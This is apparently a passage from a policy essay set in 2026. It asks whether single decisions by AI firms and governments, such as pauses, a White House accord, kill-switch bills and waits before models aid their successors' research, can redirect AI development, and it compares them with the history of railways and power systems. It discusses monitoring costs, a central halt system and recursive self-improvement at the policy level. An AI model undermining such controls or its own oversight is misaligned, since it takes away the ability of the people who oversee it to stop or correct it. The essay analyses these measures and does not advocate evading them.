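The repairs may slow OpenAI more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power the monitored work needs. If it has 120 units of computing power for such work, it now uses 20 of them for monitoring and gets a sixth less done. Over a year, this is equivalent to stopping for two months. OpenAI can buy more chips to make up the difference, and the extra computing power needed varies a lot between tasks.

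OpenAI has also made it easier to stop its research again. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a central system that can halt any of the company's research tasks within 35 seconds. The software running a model requests authorization from this system before the model answers. If the system fails, frontier research stops until the system recovers. In July OpenAI's staff had to check each workload before it could restart. An easier way to stop a run gives the company's leaders more power over it, but they still need a reason to use that power.

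Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence here that a single choice can be decisive. In February the company had dropped an earlier pledge to pause if its models outran its ability to control them. It delayed its next model anyway, just after its stock market debut, when new shareholders might have wanted growth. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. That one-day rise doesn't show whether investors welcomed the caution or expected strict rules to protect the largest companies from newcomers, as a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker complained they would.

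The delay could still be temporary. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. A six-week delay would not be decisive if the same kind of pretraining followed it, however sincere the reasons for the delay.

The companies also supply most of the evidence about their own motives. 刘 reports suspicions that developers could use safety as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. But investors were already pressing OpenAI over slow growth, which gave it commercial reasons to avoid a delay. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without the July attack, or how the industry would have developed if OpenAI had not paused. A few months is also too short a time to show whether a change lasts.

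### The White House accord and the refusal to slow down

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Two of the accord's six signatories had already made similar promises. Amodei had committed Anthropic on 12 September to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Altman had said that OpenAI would do the same. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) notes that the accord advocated similar steps. For these two companies, the accord mostly confirmed an existing promise, much as the Gauge Act confirmed a gauge that most British railways already used, so the other signatories are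 a better test of its effect.

Even the two early promises have proved hard to keep in full. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that neither company gives evaluators fully employee-like access, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. This suggests that a rival can quickly adopt one leader's public commitment, but that both companies then interpret it in ways that suit them.

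The government's refusal to slow development could matter more than the accord, because Congress and the President could stop every large American run at once. Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. A refusal is decisive only if another choice was realistically available, and some members of Congress thought one was. *OpenAI tightens controls*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to remain able to shut down their models. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders went further, proposing a ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

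These bills show that a slowdown had some support, but not that most legislators backed it. Any president would also have faced the argument that China might take the lead, the kind of pressure that Dafoe thinks limits such choices. Amodei, who wants a law to slow development, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The refusal probably reflects both Trump's own views and this pressure, and we would need a government that chose differently to tell how much each mattered.

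### Few companies, small leads

The power systems Hughes studied had hundreds of owners, whereas a handful of companies control the largest AI training runs. In principle, five or six chief executives could agree in one phone call to stop those runs.

One company acting alone has much less power, because a pause by the leader can delay the frontier only by as much as its lead. Suppose company A would finish a model in January and company B an equally capable one in March. If A delays by six weeks, such a model arrives six weeks later, but if A delays by six months, it still arrives in March, from B. Amodei estimates that leads among American companies rarely exceed a few months, and that their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds six to 12 months. On his figures, even a joint American pause would usually delay the frontier by a year at most if Chinese developers kept their pace. The delay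 could be longer if those developers learn a good deal from American models.

Concentration makes joint decisions easier, as it did for the 14 main lines in the American South. Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme for such decisions in *Coordinated pausing*. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities would pause and notify the others, who would pause related work until they had adequate safeguards. OpenAI had no such arrangement in 2026, and it complained in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards.

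In Hughes's view, stopping the runs would also leave the rest of the system in place, including the companies' contracts. Social constructivists would add that a chief executive depends on staff who disagree with one another. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions told Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future models inside the company or stop training stronger ones. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, publicly supported a limit on the most powerful systems until developers had reliable ways to control them.

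A single company can still influence others more by setting an example than by delaying. Amodei says that recruits who choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, but if he is right, a company could change what its rivals do without a long lead, provided that skilled staff remain scarce.

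### Months instead of decades

Hughes's argument about technological momentum rests on assets and interests, which in AI have built up within a few years and outlast any one model. AI could therefore gain momentum even though its models change quickly. OpenAI replaced its best public model within eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026, whereas London's electricity supply stayed fragmented for 66 years.

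Time matters even less in Arthur's model, where adopters could arrive over forty years or in one afternoon. Faster adoption leaves less time for an early push to work, but the push doesn't have to be any larger.

Groups of users can also organise quickly, as the defenders of GPT-4o did within hours. Legislators are slower. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in the next four months. The pace of releases therefore gives more influence to people who can decide within days, mainly the companies' own leaders. This gives single decisions more room to matter than they had in the railway and electricity cases. But leaders can also reverse a decision within days, and an 11-day pause leaves rivals and customers little time to adjust their plans.

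### Automated research

The most serious reason to doubt the older accounts is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Claude already writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. Amodei says AI cannot yet build a successor without people, but may soon be able to.

Automation would weaken one source of momentum, the staff whose skills and careers depend on present methods, but it would not remove the need for chips and electricity. It could also shorten pauses. OpenAI's agents found many of the faults that kept its training on hold in September, and human engineers working alone might have needed more than 11 days.

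People could also still decide what an automated researcher may do. Jedlička criticises a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, in which AI reaches superintelligence by improving itself, for assuming no outside disruption except limited resources. Anthropic has already introduced a small disruption that the model leaves out. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, nobody there may use it for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

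A delay that recurs with every model can matter much more than a single pause. Suppose each generation of AI takes 60 days to build the next and is twice as capable as the one before.

| Rule | Generations in 360 days | Capability at the end, from a start of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 6 | 64 |
| One pause of six weeks | 5.3 | 39 |
| 14-day wait after each generation | 4.9 | 29 |
| 90-day wait after each generation | 2.4 | 5 |

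The example assumes that every company follows the rule and that all work on the next model stops during each wait. In practice, a company could carry on with its older models, so the real difference would be smaller.

Path dependence offers the least reassuring answer to this objection. In Arthur's model, a technology extends its lead only when another person adopts it. An automated researcher could extend its company's lead without gaining any customers, so increasing returns could operate inside one laboratory. A decision about when to let a model work on its successor might then permanently settle which company leads. The theory allows for this, but such a decision would give a few people far more power than George Stephenson had. METR's estimate suggests that AI already speeds up Anthropic's research. It does not show that any company's lead has begun to grow by itself, and the small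 gaps between companies suggest that this had not happened by late 2026.

### What would change the score

Anthropic's delay is the next test of whether single decisions can change a technology's course. There would be evidence that they can if Anthropic extended the delay beyond January without an incident or a law prompting it, and then built a model in a clearly different way. The evidence would be stronger if a rival adopted the same delay without a recent incident of its own, or if a new chief executive reversed one company's policy while its contracts, customers and competitors stayed the same.

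Structural explanations would gain support if companies with very different leaders kept pausing for similar periods after similar incidents and resumed as soon as they had made repairs. They would also gain support if Anthropic shortened its 14-day wait when a rival pulled ahead. Researchers could check whether the companies with the largest purchase commitments pause least. Anthropic now has to publish accounts as a listed company, so outsiders can compare its commitments with how long it waits.
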